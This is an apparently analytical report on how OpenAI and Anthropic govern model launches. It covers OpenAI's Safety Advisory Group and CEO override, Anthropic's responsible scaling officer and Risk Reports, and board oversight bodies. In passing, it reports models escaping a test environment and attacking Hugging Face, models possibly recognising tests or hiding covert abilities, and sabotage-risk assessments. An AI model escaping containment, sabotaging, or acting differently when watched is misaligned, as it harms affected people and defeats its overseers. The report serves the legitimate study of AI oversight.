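To argue that malicious users could not turn the model into a weapon, staff might show that it reliably refuses dangerous requests, that monitoring would catch an offender in time, or that only trustworthy customers have access. Their evidence could include how quickly OpenAI fixes a newly discovered jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals) or how many accounts a tester can open before anyone notices. Staff may also have to consider a misaligned model, which might cause harm without any user asking for it. In that case, they could rely on human approval of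 its actions or limits on its internet access.

The SAG then has three options. It can find the safeguards adequate and recommend the launch. It can ask for further tests of them. Or it can find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or different release conditions, such as access for vetted laboratories only. The options don't include a flat recommendation not to launch, although demanding safeguards that nobody has built yet would have much the same effect. OpenAI also asks the group to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

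The recommendation goes to the chief executive, or to a person whom the chief executive has chosen, for a decision to launch or not.

### The powers in Appendix B

OpenAI divides powers between the SAG and the company's leadership in the one-page Appendix B, which defines "leadership" as the chief executive or a delegate.

| Matter | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate |
|---|---|---|
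| Membership | No stated role | Appoints the members and the chair |
| Dangerous capabilities | Assesses their level | Takes the final decision on what to do |
| Residual risk | Assesses it | May accept it |
| Launch | Recommends, with reasons | Decides |
| Resources for safeguards | Recommends investments | Provides them |
| Changes to the framework | Reviews and recommends | Decides |

Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI presents the short terms as a way to bring in fresh perspectives while keeping some experienced people. A chief executive who finds a member obstructive can also let the term run out instead of dismissing them. The chair, who makes any final decision the group needs, depends on leadership in the same way. In April 2025 a company spokesperson said that Sandhini Agarwal had led the SAG for two months and was deciding which safeguards models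 needed.

The chief executive could delegate the decision to almost anyone, and nothing in the appendix rules out the executive who is sponsoring the launch.

Leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation. OpenAI says this means the group cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by delaying it. The purpose is reasonable, because an advisory group that could hold up a launch by never finishing its report would have a veto it was never given.

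But the wording allows more than is needed to prevent delay. It could mean that the chief executive must let the SAG see the Capabilities Report but need not wait for its advice. It could also mean that the chief executive may leave the SAG out altogether, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that staff submit a report on every covered model. OpenAI could have prevented delay more simply by giving the SAG a deadline, say ten working days, and allowing a decision without its advice only after that.

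Under Appendix B, Altman may launch a model against the SAG's advice, or before it has given any. The board of directors may reverse his decision, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review it. But he does not have to wait for the directors before launching, so the SAG's review is advisory.

The framework makes a secret override harder. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. They can also report suspected violations, which the company promises to investigate and correct. Reporting helps if a team skips the tests, but much less if the chief executive reads the SAG's advice and rejects it, because rejecting advice is not a violation.

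### Who decides that safeguards are sufficient

OpenAI's central promise is that it will not deploy a High-capability model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This promise is less binding than it looks because "sufficiently" has no fixed standard, and the chief executive both makes the final judgment on the safeguards and decides whether to launch.

In the biology model example, staff might require the monitoring system to catch 95% of dangerous requests, then find in tests that it catches 88%. The SAG might judge the safeguards inadequate and recommend that only vetted laboratories have access until engineers improve the monitoring. The chief executive could follow that recommendation, or he could conclude that the model refuses most dangerous requests anyway, accept the remaining risk and release the model to everyone.

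OpenAI would then have followed its procedure. It could also claim to have kept its promise, because the chief executive judged the safeguards sufficient. The chief executive would clearly break the rule only by agreeing that the safeguards were inadequate and launching anyway.

The text seems to let leadership waive the SAG's demands as well as add to them. OpenAI states in its introduction that leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations", and Appendix B gives leadership the power to accept "any residual risks". Because OpenAI makes the SAG responsible for assessing whether safeguards are sufficient, the text could also be read more strictly, as letting leadership add to the group's demands but not waive them, though this fits the two passages less well.

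The promise still constrains OpenAI somewhat. Somebody has to write down the pass mark and the result, and OpenAI commits to publishing its reasons for major deployments. A chief executive who accepted 88% against a pass mark of 95% would have to defend that choice to colleagues, and perhaps later to the directors or a court. The pass marks would constrain OpenAI more if it published them before the tests, because outsiders could then see when a model had missed one. The framework gives examples of safeguards and ways to measure them, but OpenAI warns that they are not a definitive checklist.

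The safeguards also differ by subject, even for models at the same capability level. OpenAI requires a model rated High in biology to have protection against misuse before outside release, as well as security against theft. For a model rated High in AI self-improvement, the only specific requirement is security against theft.

### What changed after December 2023

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, labelled a beta, established the SAG and a dedicated Preparedness team. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, summarises the framework as limiting deployment and development according to a model's level of risk.

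In 2025 OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" risk levels because they had played no part in how it carried out its safety work. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and now handles it through rules on how people may use its products. A model exceptionally good at political manipulation would therefore no longer trigger a SAG review for that reason alone. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological dangers to a list of subjects for further research, arguing that building such a weapon requires classified knowledge and hard-to-obtain materials.

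A more technical change has a larger effect on the right to decide. Staff used to judge safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place. OpenAI now calls that approach flawed, and the criticism has some merit, because a model that refuses every test question can still answer a cleverer prompt. Staff now assess each safeguard separately.

The revision probably gives a truer picture of the risk, but it leaves more to judgment, because somebody has to weigh the evidence about refusals, monitoring and customer checks. With a repeated test, anyone can compare the new score with the first one.

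OpenAI's list of changes describes the new governance text as a clarification and records no change in who makes the final decision.

### New documents in 2026

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It sets a much lower bar for serious harm, which it defines as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, a subject close to the one OpenAI dropped in 2025. However, OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better way to address manipulation than testing before release, so this part of the policy is a weak release gate.

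The rule on launches resembles the earlier one. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce that risk. The company must also document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. This addition is useful because a later reviewer can check whether those conditions have occurred.

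The SAG's contribution to that document is less clear. OpenAI says that recommendations from the SAG and external experts inform the justification "as available and appropriate". That qualification may apply only to the external experts. If it also applies to the SAG, OpenAI could justify a launch without the group's advice, much as Appendix B already allows.

The new policy did not replace the *Preparedness Framework*. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and the new policy refers readers to the framework's Appendix B for details of who decides on deployments. The April 2025 version therefore appears to have remained in force, although OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year.

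In two later publications, OpenAI extended its attention to the period before a model's release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, the company argued that it should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for success at tasks. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that something is safe enough, like those prepared by aviation and nuclear engineers. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

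OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November and covers three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and public release. The company now requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. This gives people more chances to object, and an early objection is easier to accept because no customer is waiting yet. But unless OpenAI also changes Appendix B, the chief executive can still reject the SAG's objection to a public release.

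### The reported end of the Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which relayed the report, senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) gave a similar account.

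OpenAI denied the Financial Times report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW, and the company gave the same statement to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW updated its article that day.

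The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Both describe specialists who each handle one kind of risk, but they disagree about whether those specialists still form a team. OpenAI's statement adds the important fact that the specialists share a manager whose job is safety. It does not specify who combines their findings or whether they work within the groups that build the models.

CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* noted that the reported change came soon after OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped a controlled environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No source has shown that one event caused the other. In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding dangerous cyber abilities, so the company could still act on a worrying test result.

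Losing the Preparedness team would not change anyone's formal powers. Under the published framework, the SAG determines whether a model has reached a critical threshold, and Appendix B gives the Preparedness team no role, although TNW wrote that a named team had "owned" that decision. The loss could still have a large practical effect, because the SAG depends on reports that other people write. A biology specialist whose colleagues are waiting to ship the model may describe a borderline result more gently than an outsider would.

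TNW also gave the opposite argument, that a central risk team can turn into a place where warnings "go to be filed", while specialists who work beside the engineers learn of problems earlier and can get them fixed. Both effects are plausible. Having specialists work with the engineers every day, but letting somebody outside the project decide the specialists' pay and promotion, would capture most of the benefit.

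OpenAI's other changes that summer make this harder to judge. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving and that one executive would take charge of both research and safety. If Jain answers to that executive, the person responsible for building more capable models is also responsible for the evidence that they are dangerous. Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February to run the Preparedness team, moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself.

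### Whether the group should have a veto

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, recommended in its summer 2026 index of AI companies that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. In the same index, it credited OpenAI with strong external testing and a comparatively broad assessment of risks.

The chief executive's incentives are the main reason to agree with the Institute. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $1 trillion, and investors will judge Altman largely on growth. Under Appendix B he also decides how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, although most of that risk would fall on people who own no shares. When the evidence is mixed, anyone who wants a launch, even a careful person, will tend to find the reassuring evidence more convincing.

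There is also a serious case for leaving the decision with one person. If a launch goes badly, everyone knows who approved it, whereas a chief executive who needed the SAG's consent could point out that the experts had cleared the model. Schuett warned of this danger when he wrote that split responsibility becomes diluted. The SAG also considers only the risks of a launch, and somebody has to weigh them against the benefits. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help attackers, but it can also help defenders repair those flaws first.

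The accountability argument depends on people finding out what the chief executive did. OpenAI's arrangement is weak here because, although the company promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, it does not promise to disclose when the SAG advised against one. Making one person accountable for the decision is a good design only if at least the directors learn of every rejected recommendation in time to act.

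The Institute's proposal would not achieve much by itself either. The SAG's chair makes the group's final decisions, and leadership appoints the chair, so the veto would pass from the chief executive to somebody the chief executive has chosen and can replace. A chief executive who could no longer override the group would have a stronger motive to pick an agreeable chair. To make the veto independent of the chief executive, OpenAI would also have to let somebody else make the appointments.

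A smaller change would address much of the concern on both sides. If the chief executive disagreed with the SAG, OpenAI could hold the launch until the directors had ruled. The gate would then be binding, and one identifiable body would still make the final decision. The delay could be serious if a release contained an urgent security repair, so the rule would need an exception for those.

No confirmed case of OpenAI's leadership rejecting the SAG's advice appears to be public, so it is hard to say how often this happens. Altman may have accepted every recommendation, or a disagreement may have stayed inside the company. OpenAI could settle much of this without revealing technical secrets by publishing each year how many recommendations the SAG made and how many leadership rejected.

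The nearest public accusation concerns testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed after the Hugging Face attack, alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept running experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. If this is true, managers ignored safety rules when it suited them, which is relevant to how they might treat the SAG. But it would not show that Altman overruled the group on a launch, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental versions in a research environment, and OpenAI had not yet had to decide whether to release them.

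## Anthropic's responsible scaling officer

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, requires approval from both its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer (RSO). The RSO is a staff member in charge of carrying out the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets this requirement. On paper this is stronger than OpenAI's arrangement, where the chief executive may reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The policy has no rule for what happens when the RSO refuses, so it is unclear how much stronger it is.

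### The office and its holders

In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to appoint a responsible scaling officer, as Williams and Freund note. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, held the post for about a year. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over in October 2024, when version 2 came into force. Anthropic also began recruiting a head of responsible scaling, which suggests that it didn't expect Kaplan to do the daily work.

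Both men held senior technical jobs in which they helped lead development of the models that the RSO has to judge. Neither ran sales, but as founders both had a financial stake in the company. The three lines model would separate developing the models from judging them.

Version 2 expanded the officer's duties. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff tested a model and wrote a Capability Report arguing that it was well below each capability threshold. If they could not make that case for a threshold, Anthropic had to treat the model as having crossed it, and staff had to show in a Safeguards Report that the required protections were in place. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decided whether each report was good enough.

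The officer could also do two things without the chief executive's agreement. One was to order a full assessment at any time, although assessments were normally due after a large jump in a model's performance or six months of accumulated improvements. The other was to limit further training of a model just below a threshold until stronger safeguards were ready.

A decision from the last weeks of version 2 shows how much judgment the job involved. One threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as the policy would have required if the model had reached the threshold.

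Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which dropped the general commitment to pause. The new policy kept the RSO but removed the role's two independent powers over testing and training. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It made four smaller revisions by July, none of which changed the officer's list of duties.

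| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main document | Capability and Safeguards Reports on particular models | Risk Report on all covered models together |
| Timing | After a large gain in ability, or six months of improvements | Every three to six months |
| Who decides | Chief executive and RSO | Chief executive and RSO |
| When the board hears | Before the deployment goes ahead | After the two have approved the report |
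| If the evidence falls short | Stronger safeguards, or limits on the model | No fixed consequence in most cases |

### Six duties

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the RSO six duties:

- proposing changes to the policy;
- approving "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy models;
- checking that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy;
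- overseeing how staff carry out the policy, including whether they have enough resources;
- receiving and dealing with reports that somebody has broken it;
- making judgment calls on what it means and how it applies.

Some of these duties address problems that Microsoft and OpenAI ran into. Checking contracts lets Anthropic settle in advance what a partner may do with an unreleased model, which might have prevented something like the Bing trial in India. The last duty requires one named official to decide whether a model is exempt from a rule, which was the question in the GPT-4 Turbo dispute.

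The disadvantage is that so much depends on one person. The officer helps write the rules, interprets them, approves launches under them and receives complaints about breaches. Version 2.2 also made the officer personally responsible for promptly telling the board about serious breaches. Since version 3.0 the whole company has had that duty, so it is less clear who is at fault if nobody tells the board.

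### How a Risk Report reaches the officer

The Risk Report is now the main document the officer signs. In it Anthropic assesses four dangers: AI that helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, AI that helps expert teams design new ones, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and AI that greatly speeds up research. For each danger, the company must describe what its models can do, what safeguards it uses and how much risk remains. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

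Anthropic's own experts write the draft, and colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" for this. In version 3.4 Anthropic promises only to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", which could come from people close to the drafting. Anthropic also says it will usually ask trusted outsiders for comments.

A 2025 trial run followed the stricter model. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by the company's models was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic named the report's four writers and two internal reviewers, and published the internal review alongside one from METR, an outside research organisation.

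Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude may well have caught errors in the argument, but its view of the conclusion deserves little weight because a misaligned model might have reason to call itself safe.

The chief executive and the RSO then receive the draft and the comments and make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment or development plans that depend on it. They must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects most of the directors. The board and the trust have to give their own approval only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk.

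Sending Anthropic's directors the raw feedback is a useful safeguard because, unlike OpenAI's directors in 2022, they should be able to read staff objections themselves. But the policy does not require the chief executive and the RSO to answer those objections, and the directors see them only after the decision.

### Which document supports a launch

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each new model. Each report covers every model that is public on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports.

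This schedule leaves many launches between reports. The first Risk Report came out in February 2026, and the second came out in mid-August and covered models as of 15 July. Between the two reports, Anthropic released Fable 5, which the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend in June. Claude Opus 5 came out after 15 July, too late for the August report. No Risk Report covered either model on the day of its release.

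Most of the evidence for a particular launch is in the system card, a technical document about a model's tests and safeguards that Anthropic publishes at release. If the new model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly, the company must also publish an analysis of the new model's risks. Version 3.0 allowed it to include that analysis in the system card.

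The policy's drafting, criticism and approval steps apply only to Risk Reports. Anthropic sets out no equivalent procedure for system cards, so the policy does not guarantee that anyone will challenge a card before launch or send it to the directors. The RSO's power over a launch comes from the separate duty to approve "relevant" deployment decisions. The policy does not define "relevant" or specify what the officer must read first or whether the approval must be in writing.

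Refusing to sign a Risk Report would also be poorly suited to stopping a launch, because most of the models in it are already in use. If the officer found the August report too optimistic and withheld approval, Anthropic might miss its publication deadline, but customers could keep using every model in the report unless someone separately decided to withdraw one. The refusal would have more effect on future plans.

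The version 2 reports were more useful as a release gate, because Anthropic could not deploy a model without a favourable decision on its report, though it may in practice scrutinise each system card just as carefully. There are also good reasons for the slower schedule. Under its first policy, Anthropic found that testing every three months led teams to prioritise frequent tests over better ones. Authors may also find it easier to admit uncertainty when no launch depends on their report.

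### Whether the officer has a veto

On the most natural reading of the policy, the RSO has a veto. The officer and the chief executive make the determination together, and the officer's listed duties include approving deployments, so the chief executive cannot launch a model over the officer's objection without departing from the policy. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts the chief science officer among the "veto points" on big advances in capability, along with the chief executive, the board and the LTBT. Yet he calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

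Versions 2.2, 3.0 and 3.4 of the policy contain no rule for a disagreement between the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and the chief executive. The launch might wait until they agree, the board might decide, or the chief executive might prevail as the more senior. A footnote in version 2.2 came closest to a rule. It provided that Anthropic would follow the judgment of the "Responsible Scaling Officer or CEO" where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, but it did not specify whose judgment would prevail if they disagreed. Version 3 drops the footnote and leaves interpretation with the RSO. An officer could therefore rule that the policy requires both approvals, though it would take courage to delay a major launch on that basis.

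The same three versions also do not specify who appoints the RSO, how long the appointment lasts or who can end it. The RSO is an employee, so the chief executive can presumably choose a replacement unless the board has reserved that power.

Anthropic also does not require the officer, who approves each Risk Report, to be independent of the business. It has stricter rules for the outside reviewers who comment on the report. Neither a reviewer nor the reviewer's superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. McCandlish and Kaplan could not have met these requirements.

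A founder has advantages in this job. Kaplan knows the science well enough to recognise a weak argument, and dismissing him over a safety objection would be a public scandal, which may protect him better than a clause in the policy would. But that protection comes from his standing in the company, and a less prominent successor would not have it. A founder's shares also give him a financial reason to favour launching a model.

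There appears to be no public case of an RSO refusing a launch that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted. This is weak evidence either way, because two founders who have worked together for years would probably settle a dispute in conversation, and the officer may have delayed or changed a launch without outsiders hearing of it.

By the definitions used so far, the RSO's approval is closer to a binding gate than OpenAI's review, because a chief executive who ignored the RSO's refusal would be breaking Anthropic's own rule. But if Amodei can replace the RSO, the gate binds him only while he is unwilling to do that.

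### Reporting a breach

Staff who think someone has broken the policy can report it anonymously or under their own name. Under version 2.2, anonymous reports went to the RSO, and complaints about the RSO could go to a board member. The current policy offers more than one recipient, including the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If a report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a director.

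Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, correct proven breaches and protect people who report breaches from retaliation. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including those the company found to be baseless. Anthropic must promptly tell the board about any proven breach that poses a material safety risk, but it can choose whether to tell the public. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated reporting policy that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

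No matching rule covers complaints about the chief executive. An employee who believed that Amodei had launched a model without the RSO's approval could tell the RSO, who would have reason to support the complaint. If Amodei and the RSO had broken the policy together, the employee could still reach a director by naming the RSO in the report. A direct route to the board for complaints about either of them would be simpler.

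People other than the officer can also raise concerns. At least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report, and all staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. About once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether its decisions were sound.

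Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted to four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed a set of tests without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to design tests in one area to show the required safety margin. The company judged that all four posed minimal risk, which seems fair. It responded mostly by loosening or clarifying the rules, for instance by doubling the interval between tests to six months. That may have been sensible, but it shows how easily the people who miss a requirement can end up rewriting it.

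As at OpenAI, these channels work best for skipped steps, because approving a weak report in good faith breaks no rule.

### How good the evidence is

In the August 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged much the same document that the two executives had approved. They called their review "relatively lightweight".

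METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models were probably not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave less weight to Anthropic's protections and alignment training. This is less reassuring than an argument based on good safeguards, because it will stop holding as models improve. An officer who relied on it in August would need a different argument for a much stronger model, perhaps within months.

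Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. This is the more serious criticism for the officer, because if Anthropic's report on a dangerous model could look much the same as its report on a safe one, the officer's signature does little to show which kind of model it is, however careful or independent the officer is.

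METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Anthropic did list important limitations in the report, including that its models might have stronger covert abilities than it believed and might recognise tests more often than it realised. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes other disclosures, including an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

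The officer has at least been willing to approve reports that contain bad news. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out that Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". The company also revised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in the coverage of its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The disclosures were candid, but the second one means the chief executive and the RSO had approved the February report without knowing about this gap in one of the main safeguards.

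Outside criticism has so far come too late to affect the approval. In a formal external review, Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of the board and the LTBT receiving it and asks for comments within 30 days, but the executives have already signed by then. METR published its October review about two months after the August report. In May 2026, METR (2026) had found that the first Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the published text. Anthropic says it may later require external reviewers to finish before the board's review, but their comments would still reach the RSO too late to affect the approval.

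Anthropic had the right to redact the October review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. These terms were more restrictive than Anthropic's own policy, which lets formal external reviewers publish anything that is not confidential. METR expected different terms in future.

METR had much better access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

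Anthropic changed its main threshold for automated research on 8 July, a week before the date the August report covers. Under the new wording, a model does not cross the threshold if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to catch runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend may continue. This reasoning is defensible, and the board must approve any such change. But the chief executive and the RSO both propose the changes and decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

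## Boards and trusts that can overrule management

A company's directors can usually dismiss its chief executive, so they are the obvious people to appeal to when management rejects safety advice. They can turn an advisory review into a binding gate by requiring board approval for each launch, or by ruling that any objection from the reviewers suspends a launch until the board decides. Under either rule, the executive sponsoring the launch can no longer overrule the reviewers alone.

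To overrule management on a launch, directors must hear about a problem while the launch can still be delayed. They also need someone independent of the executives to examine the evidence, since part-time directors can rarely judge the results of a biological safety test themselves. Their decision must then stand even if staff and investors are furious.

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) that can halt releases. Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an outside body that influences the company mainly by electing directors.

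### Altman's removal and return

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used a board's strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had lost their confidence. The directors served a nonprofit that controlled the business, and they had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Five days later Altman was chief executive again. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft, venture capital investors and OpenAI's own employees, who held equity in a company worth more than $80 billion.

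None of these groups had a vote on who ran OpenAI, and the board kept its legal power throughout, but the directors still gave way. The company needed its researchers' work and Microsoft's money, and directors who held out might have kept control of a company with few employees left.

The crisis is an imperfect test of a release gate. Dismissing a popular chief executive put employees' shares at risk, while delaying a model by six weeks would cost far less and might not provoke a revolt. The directors had also cited a loss of confidence in Altman rather than a specific danger, so employees had no safety finding to weigh against their equity. Still, a board's power over launches depends partly on its power to dismiss the chief executive, which would be its main remedy if the executive ignored a refusal. In 2023, Altman returned within a week of his dismissal.

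### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's new board formed the SSC on 28 May 2024, the same month that Jan Leike, a departing head of safety research, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Six of the committee's nine original members worked for OpenAI: Altman, the chief scientist and four senior technical staff (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, where Altman also had a seat. Fortune (2024) noted that his role could attract scrutiny, given the recent criticism.

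The committee spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes, and its recommendations included making the committee itself independent. TIME reported that Altman, board chair Bret Taylor and the staff experts all left the committee in September 2024. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, Quora's chief executive; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. The change made the committee much more independent but removed most of the members who could read a technical safety report without help.

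OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the committee, "along with the full board", authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. It did not make clear whether the committee's four members could delay a launch if the other directors disagreed. The committee was also to approve a launch framework with "clearly defined success criteria", committed to in advance. It would rely on briefings from company leadership and regular contact with the safety teams for evidence, and OpenAI announced no separate staff for it.

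### What the attorneys general obtained

The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. OpenAI had proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but dropped that proposal under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities and could object to the plan. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them.

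California Attorney General (2025), a memorandum that OpenAI signed on 27 October, contains the more detailed terms. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments. Under both, the SSC remains a committee of the foundation's board and can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the applicable risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee could therefore overrule Altman even if he followed OpenAI's safety framework exactly and accepted the remaining risk as the framework allows.

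The committee can halt releases. It also oversees safety practices during development, but neither document lists stopping a training run among its powers.

California also obtained a term that could matter more than the power to halt. The company and the foundation must sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If this means that a launch cannot proceed until the committee approves it, OpenAI has a binding gate above its internal Safety Advisory Group. But the memorandum also describes the right as consistent with earlier practice, which OpenAI had described as an authority to delay. On that reading, a launch goes ahead unless the committee intervenes in time. The contract should settle the question. OpenAI has to send it to the attorney general but does not have to publish it.

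Several parties could enforce these terms. The foundation can hold the company to the contract or replace its directors. California's attorney general can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the attorney general's written consent. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", but Delaware's announcement specifies no court or penalty. Neither document provides for enforcement by employees or users.

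An attorney general would have to learn of a breach before acting on it. California's officials can meet the foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year and senior company staff every quarter, but OpenAI doesn't have to bring SSC members to these meetings or report a launch that the SSC opposed. OpenAI must give notice before materially changing the SSC's authority, but the memorandum doesn't require notice before replacing its members. A foundation board that found the SSC obstructive could therefore appoint more compliant members without giving notice.

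The terms do improve the committee's access to information. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever the company's directors receive. This access would help if executives told the directors about a problem but nobody told the committee. It would not have revealed the Bing test in India, because Altman did not mention the test to the directors.

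The committee could also get staff from the company, which must lend the foundation employees free of charge when the foundation reasonably needs them. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. Borrowed employees would still depend on the company for their careers, so an outside technical team on the foundation's payroll would be better placed to contradict the executives.

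Critics doubt that the foundation would ever use its powers. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control "is illusory", because there was no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the business. The overlap between the two boards supports this doubt. Kolter must stay off the company's board, and the foundation had a year to ensure that at least one more of its directors served only on the foundation's board, but the rest could sit on both. OpenAI answers that on safety and security questions the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' interests. This rule helps a director who wants to resist investors, but the directors of 2023 had similar legal freedom and their decision was still reversed.

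OpenAI has since described the committee's role more loosely. In November 2026 it wrote that its risk determinations "may be" reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the SSC. That wording is hard to reconcile with a right to approve major launches, though it may only reflect that minor decisions don't go to directors.

### How Anthropic's trust elects directors

Anthropic created its trust in 2023. It was designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and it gave them a special class of stock, Class T, that carries no right to profits. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trustees would at first elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones.

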